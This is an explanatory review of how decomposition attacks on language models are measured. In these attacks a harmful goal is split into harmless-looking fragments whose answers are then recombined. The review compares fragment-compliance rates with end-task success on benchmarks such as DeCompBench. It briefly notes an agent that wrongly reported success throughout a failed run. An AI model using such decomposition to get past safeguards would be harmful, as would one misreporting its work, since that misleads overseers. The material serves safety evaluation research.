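# Measuring Decomposition Attacks by Final Outcome Rather Than by Fragments Answered

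## Decomposition attacks and the points at which success can be measured

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to write replies to whatever a user types. Some of those replies could help a person do harm, so before releasing a model, companies give it safety training, which teaches it to refuse certain requests. The older form of this training treats each request as either safe or unsafe, and teaches the model to comply fully with safe requests and refuse unsafe ones outright (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*).

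The decision then depends on the apparent intent of the request. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI give an example in which the company's o3 model fully answered a neutrally worded technical question but refused a different wording that asked for exactly the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the training so that the reward depends on the reply. A helpfulness score is multiplied by a safety score, so a plainly unsafe reply earns nothing however helpful it is. A model trained this way can answer in full, offer general guidance without working detail, or decline and suggest something else. General guidance makes refusals harder to count because it is neither a refusal nor quite an answer. Partial refusals, which decline or warn but still give some usable content, cause the same problem.

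Under either kind of training, the model should answer harmless requests, and a model that refused everything with a conceivable bad use would be of little use. Decomposition attacks depend on the model answering such requests. The attacker splits a harmful goal into subquestions or subtasks, called fragments, that each look harmless, submits them separately, and then combines the answers. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the benign analogy of a person building a robot who asks separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. The questions do not resemble one another, but the person can combine the answers to build the robot.

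*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026), which introduces a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for decomposition attacks, defines them in more detail. The whole task must be harmful, no single step may complete it, and each step must be benign in isolation. A weak model without safeguards must also be unable to do the whole task directly, since otherwise the attacker would have no reason to split it.

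A decomposition attack has three roles. The attacker has the goal. The target model is the safeguarded model that receives the fragments, and evaluators want to measure its risk. The recombiner turns the answers into a final answer, plan or product. It may be the attacker or a second model; Liao and colleagues, who call it the composer, allow for both. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that an attacker would use two models because the strong one has the knowledge but refuses the task as a whole, while the weak one complies with anything but knows too little.

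A poor final product may mean that the target model's answers contained little useful material, or that the recombiner combined useful material badly. Liao and colleagues address this ambiguity by changing only the target model and keeping the goals, the recombiner and the judges the same.

The idea of decomposition attacks goes back at least to *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023), which described "Mosaic Prompts", where a user collects permissible outputs in separate contexts and combines them into an impermissible one. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) added a second model and showed experimentally that a frontier model and a weak model together can complete harmful tasks far more often than either can alone. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) automated the attack for questions and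 proposed judging it by what the attacker learns.

### A harmless example: the drink recipe

Suppose a rival firm wants to copy a company's secret drink recipe. The rival needs five facts, and the drink comes out right only if all five are correct. No single question reveals the recipe. The rival can send its questions to one of two target models.

Model A answers all five questions, each correctly with probability 0.8. A rival who uses Model A relies on it for all five answers and cannot tell which are wrong. Model B answers three of the questions, each correctly with probability 0.98, and refuses the other two. The rival can look up those two answers without error in a public handbook. The baseline, which is the rival's probability of success without either model, is 0.30.

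This example assumes that errors are independent, to keep the arithmetic short. Real errors probably cluster, since a model that gets one fact about a subject wrong may well get related facts wrong. Model A looks more dangerous by a count of answers, five to three, but whether it is depends on what happens after the answers arrive.

### From request to harm

Five steps separate the rival's first question from any loss to the company, and the attack can fail at each one.

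| Link | In the recipe example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| The target model answers a fragment | Model B answers three questions of five | Fragment compliance rate |
| The answer is correct and useful | The fact matches the company's recipe | Accuracy against known answers |
| The recombiner combines the answers | The rival writes out a full recipe | Rating of the assembled plan; information leakage |
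| The combined product works | The drink tastes the same | End-task success rate, with or without partial credit; uplift |
| Harm follows | The company loses customers | None of the above |

The fragment compliance rate, the share of fragments that the target model answers instead of refusing, is the easiest of these measures to obtain. A judge, usually another language model but sometimes a person, only has to sort replies into answers and refusals, without checking whether the answers are true. The rate still depends on how partial refusals are classified. Liao and colleagues put fragments of 600 harmful goals to eight models and classed 3.18% of the replies as hard refusals, 7.17% as partial refusals and 89.65% as neither. Counting the partial refusals as answers instead of refusals therefore raises the average compliance rate by about seven percentage points.

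Many answers may not be correct. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and biology, and then applied eight jailbreaks, which are attacks meant to get past a model's refusals. The jailbreaks got past the refusals in mathematics, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. The size of the loss may differ for decomposition attacks, since a fragment that looks harmless may not need a jailbreak. But the distinction between an answer and a correct answer still applies, and it accounts for the whole difference between 0.8 and 0.98 in the recipe example.

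The recombiner combines the answers into an assembled plan, the written product that exists before anyone carries it out. Evaluators can have judges rate this plan. Liao and colleagues showed four language models two recombined outputs for the same goal and asked which gave more practical help towards it. Such a comparison can rank target models, but the better of two plans may still fail. Evaluators can also set aside the plan's text and calculate information leakage, which is how far the set of answers moves an adversary's belief towards the forbidden answer.

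The end-task success rate is the share of harmful goals that the attacker actually completes after recombination. Jones and colleagues also focus on the final outcome in their formal definition of the attack, in which the adversary wins if it eventually produces an output that meets a stated condition. The definition does not require the frontier model to produce anything malicious, so an attack can succeed even if an inspector who reads that model's replies one at a time finds every one acceptable.

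How close a study gets to this link depends on how it checks the product. Kothamasu and colleagues tested agents (language models that can operate software) on 253 tasks in a simulated workplace with databases, file storage and messaging. Each task has checkpoints, conditions that a successful attack must bring about, such as a particular file having reached a particular folder. Fixed rules alone decide 74.9% of the checkpoints, and a language model helps judge the rest. A task counts as a full success only if every checkpoint passes, but an incomplete attack earns partial credit for the share it passes. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge whether a program would work, which is closer to rating a plan than to testing a product. Brown and colleagues scored multiple-choice questions, where a correct answer shows that the attacker has a piece of knowledge but not a working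 result. To measure uplift, they subtracted the score the weak model gets alone.

None of these studies measured harm. A drink that tastes the same costs the company nothing until customers buy it, and an evaluator in a laboratory has no customers to observe. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that the research it builds on does not establish that an automated score measures realised harm. The end-task success rate is also only a proxy for harm, though it is the closest an experiment can get without causing the harm itself.

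The links need separate measures because they do not always hold or break together. They nearly did in the study by Brown and colleagues, where the success of decomposition attacks rose and fell closely with the share of fragments that the target model answered. In the simulated workplace, however, six of the seven agents refused some part of only 5.5% to 16.6% of the split tasks, yet completed only 42.7% to 68.3% of them. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute between 67.9% and 97.2% of the uncompleted tasks, depending on the agent, to errors in carrying out the steps. Someone who saw only the refusal rates would have guessed that nearly every attack worked. One plausible reason for the difference between the studies is that less can go wrong after the fragments are answered when the final task is a multiple-choice question than when it is operating a database.

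### What "attack success rate" means

Most research on attacks against language models reports an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, begin with the usual definition, the fraction of attacks that a judge deems successful in eliciting undesirable behaviour, and then show that the name is misleading because the rate is normally a fraction of goals rather than of attacks. An evaluator takes a list of goals, allows up to some number of attempts at each, and has a judge mark every reply as a success or a failure. A goal counts as met if any of its replies is a success, and the rate is the fraction of goals on the list that are met.

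Every part of that procedure can change the measured success rate, and the judge's standard alone can move it across most of the scale. Nguyen and colleagues ran one attack on 150 combinations of request and model. It succeeded in 96.0% of cases when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and in 2.7% when a language model scored the replies for refusal, specificity and convincingness. They reviewed 50 replies from one of the target models and found that 31 only restated the request. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) had already objected to evaluations that counted the absence of a refusal as success.

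The number of attempts matters almost as much. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 0.01 and K is 392, that chance is 0.98. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because an earlier study had used that many replies per goal for its own method but only one per goal for a competing method. The study compared the resulting success rates, which were 0.89 and 0.31. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

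A judge can also be equally accurate on two models and still misrank them. In an example constructed by Chouldechova and colleagues, both models have a true attack success rate of 0.5 and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates nevertheless average 0.60 and 0.46, because the judge counts more failed attacks as successes on the first model and misses more successful attacks on the second. The researchers conclude that two attack success rates can be compared only if both are valid estimates of the same quantity.

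In research on decomposition attacks, the first of those conditions often fails because authors use "attack success rate" for measurements at different points in the attack. Kothamasu and colleagues use it for the share of tasks with every checkpoint passed, which is an end-task success rate. Brown and colleagues measure something similar for their questions and call it the misuse rate. Glukhov and colleagues use "attack success rate" in two senses within one paper. They first give the customary definition, the proportion of times that an attack forces the target model to return an explicitly forbidden output. In their own results, it is the share of questions the attacker's model answered correctly after the attack, out of those it had answered wrongly before. A flawless decomposition attack scores zero under the customary definition, because the target model never returns anything forbidden,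 but 100% under the later one.

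## Counting the fragments a model answers

In the recipe example, the fragment compliance rate is 100% for Model A, which answers all five questions, and 60% for Model B, which answers three.

### Variants of the rate

A study usually covers many goals, so the evaluator has to choose how to combine their results. The simplest way is to pool the fragments from every goal and divide the number the model answers by the total. The evaluator could instead calculate a rate for each goal and average those rates. The two results agree when every goal has the same number of fragments, as with the five per goal in the study by Liao and colleagues. They can differ in the simulated workplace of Kothamasu and colleagues, whose tasks have between three and nine subtasks, because a nine-part task counts three times as much in the pooled rate as a three-part one.

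A stricter variant is the share of goals for which the model refuses no fragment at all. A goal's score is the product of its a values, so a single refusal brings it to zero. Model A still scores 100%, but Model B scores 0%. The rule makes sense if one missing answer ruins the attempt and the attacker cannot get that answer elsewhere. It also lowers scores on long tasks, because a model that answers each fragment independently with probability c will answer all n fragments of a goal with probability c^n. DeepSeek-Chat, one of the eight models that Liao and colleagues tested, gave hard refusals to 11.07% of its fragments. If those refusals were independent, 0.8893^5, or 56%, of its goals would have no refusals. Refusals probably cluster on the most alarming goals, though, which would leave more goals without any.

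Partial refusals complicate both variants because an evaluator who wants a single number has to decide how much weight to give them. Liao and colleagues report them separately from hard refusals, which give no useful information beyond generic safety advice.

Suppose a rival asks one target model five questions about each of four drinks and gets these replies:

| Drink | Full answers | Partial refusals | Hard refusals |
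|---|---|---|---|
| Cola | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Lemonade | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Ginger beer | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Tonic water | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 14 | 3 | 3 |

The same twenty replies give five different scores:

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fragments, partial refusals count as answers | 17 of 20 | 85% |
| Share of fragments, partial refusals count as half an answer | 15.5 of 20 | 77.5% |
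| Share of fragments, partial refusals count as refusals | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| Share of goals with no refusal, partial refusals count as answers | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Share of goals with no refusal, partial refusals count as refusals | 1 of 4 | 25% |

Counting a partial refusal as half an answer is arbitrary, because the refusal may withhold the only figure the rival needs or may supply that figure with a warning.

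The rule for counting partial refusals can also change which of two models looks safer. In the data of Liao and colleagues, GPT-5.2 gave hard refusals to 1.80% of fragments and partial refusals to 19.23%, while DeepSeek-Chat gave hard refusals to 11.07% and partial refusals to 4.97%. If partial refusals count as answers, GPT-5.2 complied with 98.2% of fragments and DeepSeek-Chat with 88.9%. If they count as refusals, the figures fall to 79.0% and 84.0%, and GPT-5.2 goes from the fourth most compliant of the eight models to the least. Liao and colleagues call partial refusal the "critical failure mode" for these attacks, since a model can recognise a danger and still give the recombiner something useful. On that view, it is better to count partial refusals as answers, at least until someone checks what they contain.

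### What published studies count

Kothamasu and colleagues count refusals by goal. Their refusal rate is the fraction of "tasks across the dataset on which the agent issues a safety refusal", and a task counts as refused if the agent declines any one of its subtasks. The highest rate they found on split tasks was 16.6%. If every task had six subtasks, which is the average, the agent could have refused anywhere from 2.8% of subtasks (one in each affected task) to 16.6% (all six). The 16.6% therefore can't be compared directly with the 3.18% of fragments that received a hard refusal in the study by Liao and colleagues.

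*MoCHA* (Zhou, Wahed and colleagues, 2025) spreads malicious programming tasks over several turns of a conversation and reports how often models reject them. The rejection rate was 45.0 points lower on these conversations than on single prompts for GPT-4o, and 54.1 points lower for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, both models from 2024. The paper tests whether code works only for ordinary programming exercises, so its results don't show how often an attacker would have obtained a working malicious program. The rejection rate also doesn't record when a model refused, and a model that refuses only at the last turn may already have written most of the code.

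Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, report a Safety Ratio, which resembles a refusal rate but counts more than refusals as safe. They place all the fragments of a harmful request in one prompt and ask the model to describe the procedure they imply, so the target model also recombines the fragments. A judge scores each reply from 1 to 5 for how far it fulfils the original request, and the Safety Ratio is the share of replies that score below 5. A flat refusal, a confused reply and a detailed answer with one gap all count as safe. Across 15 models, the average Safety Ratio in short prompts was 100% when the request appeared in full and between 52% and 60% when the model had to put it together from fragments. Because only a top score counts as unsafe, the share of replies that gave the attacker some help was probably higher than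 the share counted as unsafe.

Definitions vary just as much outside research on decomposition. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed thirteen sets of prompts for testing whether models refuse to write malicious code, and concluded that refusal rates from different sets measure "non-equivalent constructs". One reason is that some prompts ask for an explanation and others for a program. In unpublished tests by the same researchers, thirteen coding models refused nearly all requests for harmful information but fewer requests for the matching programs. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across models. Splitting a goal into questions may therefore produce a quite different compliance rate from splitting it into programming tasks.

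### Checking that fragments are harmless

The rate is informative about decomposition only if the fragments look harmless. The usual check is to show each fragment to a guard model, a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Kothamasu and colleagues showed each subtask, without the others or the overall goal, to three guard models that had not been used to build the tasks. The guard models labelled 96.5% to 97.3% of the subtasks benign. On a random sample of 150 subtasks, human labels matched the guard models' labels 94.7% to 98.7% of the time.

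These figures are reassuring about the typical fragment, but less so about the exceptions. If about 3% of fragments are harmful, a sample of 150 would contain four or five of them, and a guard model that labelled everything benign would still agree with people about 97% of the time. Harmful fragments also affect a larger share of whole tasks. With six subtasks per task and 3% of subtasks flagged at random, about 17% of tasks would contain at least one flagged subtask. The highest refusal rate on split tasks in the same study is about the same, so some of those refusals may have been ordinary refusals of harmful subtasks.

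A fragment can also be incomplete without being harmless. Fu and colleagues had a separate model check all 300 of their sets of fragments. It found that no single fragment stated the full request, and that in 98.3% of the sets the fragments together implied it. But 53.7% of the sets contained at least one fragment with a cue that something was wrong. A test only for completeness would have missed those cues and passed all 300 sets. Fu and colleagues acknowledge the cues and do not claim that their fragments are neutral.

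Brown and colleagues compared a language model's internal representations of fragments with its representations of other questions. Most fragments were close to questions from an existing test that models readily answer, while jailbreak prompts were close to questions that models refuse. This is evidence that a model will probably answer the fragments, but weaker evidence that they are harmless, because the test covers knowledge that borders on misuse.

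Fragments can reveal the attacker's goal even after rewording meant to hide it. Liao and colleagues had a model rewrite every question in neutral terms, yet one of the published rewrites still refers to a "false emergency alert". DeepSeek-Chat refused it, GPT-5.2 declined but listed some relevant considerations, and the small model Gemma3-1B answered. These replies are weak evidence of how the models handle a well-disguised fragment. If a model refuses because of the revealing words, the measured compliance rate is lower than a more careful attacker would get. A model that answers anyway has failed an ordinary safety test, and the evaluator would be wrong to attribute its answer to decomposition.

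The conversations in *MoCHA* raise the same difficulty because they are designed to grow more openly malicious as they go on. Zhou and colleagues label each turn on a four-step scale from benign to malicious, but the label describes the whole conversation up to that point. Someone would have to label each turn again without the turns before it to find out whether it would pass as harmless on its own.

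### What counting is good for

Counting the fragments a model answers takes far less work than checking finished tasks. Liao and colleagues graded 24,000 replies with one openly available model, which returned a readable verdict every time. To check finished tasks, Kothamasu and colleagues had to start a fresh set of databases and other services for each task and run the tasks one after another. This took about 15 hours per model for the undivided tasks alone.

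It is less certain that automated judges recognise refusals reliably. Young and Moody found that none of the thirteen prompt sets came with a statistic for how well raters agreed on the refusal labels. They recommend a panel of judges from different developers and a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Fu and colleagues did find high agreement among three independent judges, with a kappa above 0.92 for every pair, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But those judges scored whether a reply fulfilled the request, and it may be harder to distinguish a partial refusal from a cautious answer.

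Counting also avoids a hazard of the other measures. An evaluator who combines the answers to a dangerous biology question to see whether the result would work has produced what the safeguards are meant to prevent. Counting lets the evaluator grade each reply separately and discard it, without combining any of them.

The strongest reason to count the fragments a model answers is that refusal is the part of the attack the developer controls. End-task success also depends on the recombiner's skill and the attacker's tools, which a developer cannot change by retraining the model. Liao and colleagues use refusal rates to explain a separate result. Outputs assembled from DeepSeek-Chat's answers did worse than those assembled from some smaller models' answers, and a likely reason is that its many hard refusals left the recombiner with less to work with. Liao and colleagues describe the refusal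 rate as a "local diagnostic" and "not a standalone safety score".

Even as a diagnostic, the count of answered fragments needs two controls. The first is for ability, because a model may fail to answer out of confusion. Liao and colleagues grade an empty or irrelevant reply as a hard refusal. Fu and colleagues controlled for ability by splitting harmless goals in the same way as harmful ones. In the longest prompts, GPT-oss-20b worked out every harmless goal from four fragments, so confusion is unlikely to explain the 40% of its replies to harmful goals that counted as safe.

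The other control is for excessive caution, since a fall in fragment compliance is an improvement only if the model still answers similar questions from people with no harmful goal. A model that refuses everything has a compliance rate of zero, and one that learns to refuse harmless-looking fragments may well refuse innocent users too. Fu and colleagues tested a small model before and after SafePATH safety training. Its average Safety Ratio on split requests rose from 34.2% to 82.3%, but its refusals of harmless prompts in a separate test also rose, from 1.6% to 41.2%.

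### Reading the count as risk

None of this makes the fragment compliance rate a measure of risk. To treat a model that answers more fragments as more dangerous, an evaluator has to assume four things:

1. The attacker needs the answers to reach the goal.
2. The answers the model gives are correct and useful.
3. The recombiner can combine them into something that works.
4. The attacker could not have got them elsewhere.

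The attacker may not need every answer. Liao and colleagues split every goal into exactly five questions, although some goals presumably depend on only two or three facts. If the rival in the recipe example also asked about the colour of the bottle cap, a model that answered would gain a point without helping the rival make the drink. The count also gives every fragment equal weight, so a model that explains four trivial matters and withholds the one essential quantity scores 80%.

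A fragment counts as answered even if the answer is wrong or too vague to act on. Under the grading rules of Liao and colleagues, the judge assesses only refusal behaviour and records no refusal for a poor answer that contains no words of refusal. This is sensible for measuring refusals, but it means that a weak model can score higher than a strong one simply because it tries to answer everything. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest of the eight models in the study, had the highest compliance rate, with 98.57% of its replies showing no refusal of any kind.

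Correct answers may still not fit together. The target model answers each fragment without seeing the others, so one answer may assume a one-litre batch of the drink and another a hundred-litre batch. The goal may also require practical skill that no written answer supplies. Fu and colleagues checked that the fragments jointly imply the request, which is a useful first test. Leaving out the five sets that failed it changed the Safety Ratios of two models by no more than about two points. But it is easier for fragments to imply a goal than to enable it. A list of five ingredients may show that someone is copying a cola without being enough to make one.

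Finally, an answer adds little to the risk if the attacker could have found it with a search engine or gotten it from a model without safeguards. Brown and colleagues found that these two methods are enough to solve most of the tasks in existing safety tests. On such tasks, even a compliance rate of 100% may give an attacker almost nothing new. Refusals lose their value for the same reason. Model B's two refusals, for example, do not delay a rival who has the public handbook.

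An evaluator can make some of these assumptions safer by choosing the goals carefully. Brown and colleagues kept only questions that weak models got wrong and on which several strong models agreed when they answered. This makes it less likely that the attacker could succeed alone and more likely that a capable model knows the answer, which may partly explain why compliance and success rose together in their study.

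## How a high answer count can overstate risk

Model A has a fragment compliance rate of 100%, but each of its five answers has only a 0.8 probability of being correct. The probability that all five are correct is 0.8^5, or about 0.33, so an attacker who needs all five fails about two times in three.

### The product rule

More generally, if each of n steps succeeds with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^n. As *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) explains, this rule assumes that every step has the same chance of success regardless of how the others went, and that the model never corrects a mistake, so a single error ruins the task. On those assumptions, the longest task a model can finish with probability s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. A rival who wants an even chance of getting every fact right can rely on Model A for about three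 facts and on a model with 0.98 accuracy for about 34, even though the two models have identical compliance rates if both answer every question.

Sinha and colleagues also tested how far real models depart from the rule. They gave each model a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this experiment, was almost always right on the first turn, but its chance of getting every total right fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy on each turn dropped as the conversation went on, partly because the models made more mistakes when the conversation already contained some. Models that reason before answering did not show this effect. It should also matter less in a decomposition attack if the attacker opens a new conversation for every fragment, because the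 model then doesn't see its earlier mistakes.

Assuming that every step is equally likely to succeed can make the product too low. Suppose Model A gets every fact right for half of the drinks a rival might want to copy, and each fact right with probability 0.6 for the other half. Its average accuracy is still 0.8, but its chance of getting all five facts right is now (1 + 0.6^5)/2, or about 0.54.

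The same difficulty came up in research on how success falls as tasks get longer. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. This is the product rule in continuous form. Ord later withdrew the proposal in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because a new analysis found that the chance of failure falls as a task proceeds. Agents therefore do better on long tasks than the constant rate predicts. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) explains that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve even if agents did not become more reliable partway through a task, since they fail the hard tasks early and the easy ones remain. Distinguishing the two explanations requires repeated runs of the same task. Under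 either one, extending the product rule from short tasks to long ones will tend to underestimate the attacker.

### Retries

An attacker can also try again. If the rival can taste that the drink is wrong and asks all five questions afresh each time, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.8^5)^3, or about 0.70. This is more than twice the chance for a single attempt, 0.8^5, or about 0.33.

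Knowing which fact is wrong helps even more. If the rival can check each fact separately and ask for it up to three times, the probability of getting each fact right is 1 − 0.2^3 = 0.992, and the probability of getting all five right is 0.96. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applies the same principle to a long harmless task by splitting it into the smallest possible steps and dealing with errors at each one.

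These gains depend on being able to recognise a correct result. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) had a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answer mathematics problems repeatedly. With 100 tries per problem, at least one answer was correct for 82.9% of the problems, and with 10,000 tries this rose to 98.44%. But when automatic methods had to choose one answer per problem, the largest improvement by any method over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. According to *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), only a few fields offer a dependable check, such as running a program against its tests or comparing a number with a known answer. A rival who can taste the drink can check each version of the recipe, but an attacker whose plan can be tried only once gains little from a second version because they can't tell which is right.

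Retries also help less when the model repeats its errors. In the example with two kinds of drink, three attempts raise the rival's chance only from 0.54 to 0.61, because most failures are on drinks that the model knows poorly. Clustered errors therefore help an attacker who has one attempt but hurt one who has several. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a related effect when they varied the settings that control the randomness of a model's replies. At most settings, a single attempt succeeded about 20% of the time on average. But the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with randomness, because more of the requests then had some small chance of succeeding. Evaluators therefore have to run retries rather than infer their effect from an average success rate.

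### Results from DeCompBench

DeCompBench, a simulated workplace benchmark by Kothamasu and colleagues, shows how compliance compares with success when agents have to carry out a task. Its 253 harmful tasks break down into 1,522 subtasks. The researchers gave every agent each task both whole and as a sequence of subtasks. They cleared the conversation history between subtasks to imitate an attacker who uses a different account for each one, so the agent could carry work forward only through changes to the environment, such as a saved file.

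The refusal and attack success rates are defined as before, so a task counts as refused if the agent declines even one subtask, and as a full success only if it passes every checkpoint. Kothamasu and colleagues also report a checkpoint pass rate, the share of checkpoints passed across all tasks. They class a task as a capability failure if the agent neither refused nor fully completed it. The table gives the results in percent, and its last column divides the full successes by the number of split tasks on which the agent refused nothing.

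| Agent | Refused, undivided | Refused, split | Full success, undivided | Full success, split | Checkpoints passed, split | Full success among unrefused split tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 68.3 | 87.4 | 72.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 68.1 | 87.2 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5 | 92.9 | 9.1 | 0.0 | 64.4 | 77.5 | 70.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 53.0 | 72.8 | 56.1 |
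| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7 | 16.6 | 0.0 | 48.2 | 70.2 | 57.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 14.6 | 0.0 | 42.7 | 61.9 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 32.0 | 64.5 | 32.6 |

Six of the seven agents refused at least 88% of the undivided tasks and completed almost none of them. Splitting the tasks made every agent refuse less and complete more. Qwen3-Coder-30B refused the fewest split tasks, which made it the most dangerous agent by that measure, but it also completed the fewest. It refused nothing on 98.2% of tasks, and an evaluator who treated that figure as its success rate would have overstated its success threefold.

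Most of each agent's incomplete split tasks were capability failures. Misuse of a service, such as a malformed command, was the most common cause for four of the seven agents, but no single cause explained more than 30% of any agent's capability failures. In one of the GPT-5-mini runs, the agent misread a reply and passed the wrong value to the next subtask. Every later step used that value. The agent reported success throughout, and a count of answered fragments would have given the run the maximum score.

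GPT-5-mini's errors also tended to come late. In 57% of its capability failures, the first error was in the last third of the subtasks, compared with 28% in the first third and 15% in the middle. If every subtask were equally likely to go wrong, first errors would be slightly more common near the beginning, because a run that fails early cannot have its first error later. The final subtasks were therefore probably harder, and an agent could get most subtasks right and still fail the task.

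The checkpoint results suggest that the product rule would have underestimated the attacker's chances on DeCompBench, which has about 1,030 checkpoints, or roughly four per task. If each checkpoint passed or failed independently, Claude Opus 5's pass rate of 61.9% would imply full success on about 0.619^4, or 15%, of tasks, but it completed 42.7%. For GPT-5-mini, the same calculation gives 58%, but the actual figure was 68.3%. The calculation is rough because tasks have different numbers of checkpoints, but gaps this large suggest that failures cluster in particular tasks.

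Under the rule, success should also fall as the number of subtasks grows, but Kothamasu and colleagues found no consistent trend. They caution that the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the number of subtasks, because tasks with more subtasks also differ in other ways, and only one task has three subtasks and only one has nine.

### Where compliance no longer separates models

The refusal rate is a better guide when the tasks are easier. Kothamasu and colleagues ran three of their agents on MT-AgentRisk, an earlier benchmark. The agents completed about 30% of its tasks when the tasks were undivided. On the split tasks, Qwen3-Coder-30B had both the lowest refusal rate, 7.4%, and the highest success rate, 50.7%. Its lead was small, since GPT-5-mini refused 24.4% and completed 48.5%. On DeCompBench, however, the agent that refused least also completed least. The difference may be that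 the weaker agent could manage the easier tasks, so refusing less often did more to raise its success rate.

A count of answers cannot rank models when nearly all of them answer nearly everything. *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) split each of 199 programming goals into three routine-looking work orders. Each goal was to introduce a security flaw into a web application, and a test program checked whether the finished application contained it. Nine coding agents refused only twice across all the runs, yet full success ranged from 53.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 85.9% for GPT 5.3. Some of the other agents produced applications that would not run. Excluding these raises Gemini 3 Flash's success rate from 65.8% to 70.4%, although an attacker would gain nothing from a broken application. Steinberg and Gal kept only about half of their candidate goals after checking that the work orders looked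 routine and that the intended solution worked, which probably raised both compliance and success.

### A model that refuses nothing and completes nothing

A control experiment in DeCompBench gives the clearest case of a misleading count. To show that their tasks were too difficult for a weak model without safeguards, Kothamasu and colleagues used a version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, that had been altered to stop it refusing. It refused none of the 253 undivided tasks, so ranking the models by refusals would make it the most dangerous in the study. But it completed none of those tasks and passed only 5.9% of the checkpoints, fewer than any of the seven main agents, even though six of those agents refused about nine in ten undivided tasks.

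The control shows that willingness to comply is not enough to complete these tasks. It covers one run on undivided tasks, so it does not show how the weak model would do if someone split the tasks for it. It also does not show that every model an attacker could download would fail, since the openly available Qwen3-Coder-30B completed 15.7% of the undivided tasks.

### Why larger models completed fewer tasks

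Ability does not explain the whole pattern either. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on split tasks was 20 percentage points lower than that of GPT-5-mini, a smaller model from the same developer, and Claude Opus 5's was 25 points lower than Claude Haiku 4.5's. Kothamasu and colleagues ran the larger models only once, but chance is unlikely to explain either gap, because with 253 tasks the standard error of a success rate near 50% is about three points.

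Refusals account for part of the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.9 percentage points more of the split tasks than GPT-5-mini, and Claude Opus 5 refused 8.4 points more than Claude Haiku 4.5. Even if every extra refusal had prevented a success, refusals would explain only about half of the gap in successes between the GPT models and a third of the gap between the Claude models. The larger models still completed fewer tasks than the smaller ones among those on which they refused nothing.

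After reading records of the runs, Kothamasu and colleagues attributed these failures to "overthinking". They tested every model at its default reasoning setting, so they did not check whether less reasoning would have helped. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for coding agents carrying out physical tasks. None of the agents refused anything. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached an unsafe outcome in 72.22% of cases at low reasoning effort, 75.00% at medium and 94.29% at high. These results count against any general rule that more reasoning makes agents less able to finish harmful tasks, but they do not refute the explanation for DeCompBench, because the tasks and the model were both different.

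Any incomplete task without an explicit refusal counts as a capability failure, so some of these failures may have come from agents that were able to do the task but quietly did something safer. When Steinberg and Gal asked outright for the flawed software, the Claude agents mostly refused, while OpenAI's agents mostly wrote a secure version without refusing. GPT 5.4 produced the flaw in only 9.3% of these direct requests, compared with 61.8% when the work was split. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) also cautions that a model that has not explicitly refused is not necessarily willing to comply. One of DeCompBench's failure categories covers agents that took a related action instead of the one specified, which could include such safer substitutions.

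The distinction matters for predicting risk, because the next model may not have the same inability. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested agents that operate phones and sorted their behavior into safe actions, unsafe actions, and cases where the agent did nothing relevant at the decisive moment. Agents with more general skill at using phones tended to avoid the third outcome more often, with a correlation of 0.906. If the same holds for decomposition attacks, a model's failure to complete the task after answering every fragment offers little lasting protection. A high answer count may then overstate the risk from the current model but still be a reasonable indication of the risk from its successor.

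### How far the success rates carry over

The DeCompBench success rates could be too high or too low for attacks on other systems. The agents worked with simulated services, and other systems would have different tools and weaknesses. All the tasks are in English, and nearly half concern audit tampering or financial crime. One automated decomposer produced all the subtasks, and another might have drawn more refusals or led to fewer errors. A real attacker could also rewrite a failed step, whereas the benchmark sends a prepared sequence. The agents did retry commands that a service rejected, but retrying is less useful than having an attacker revise the plan.

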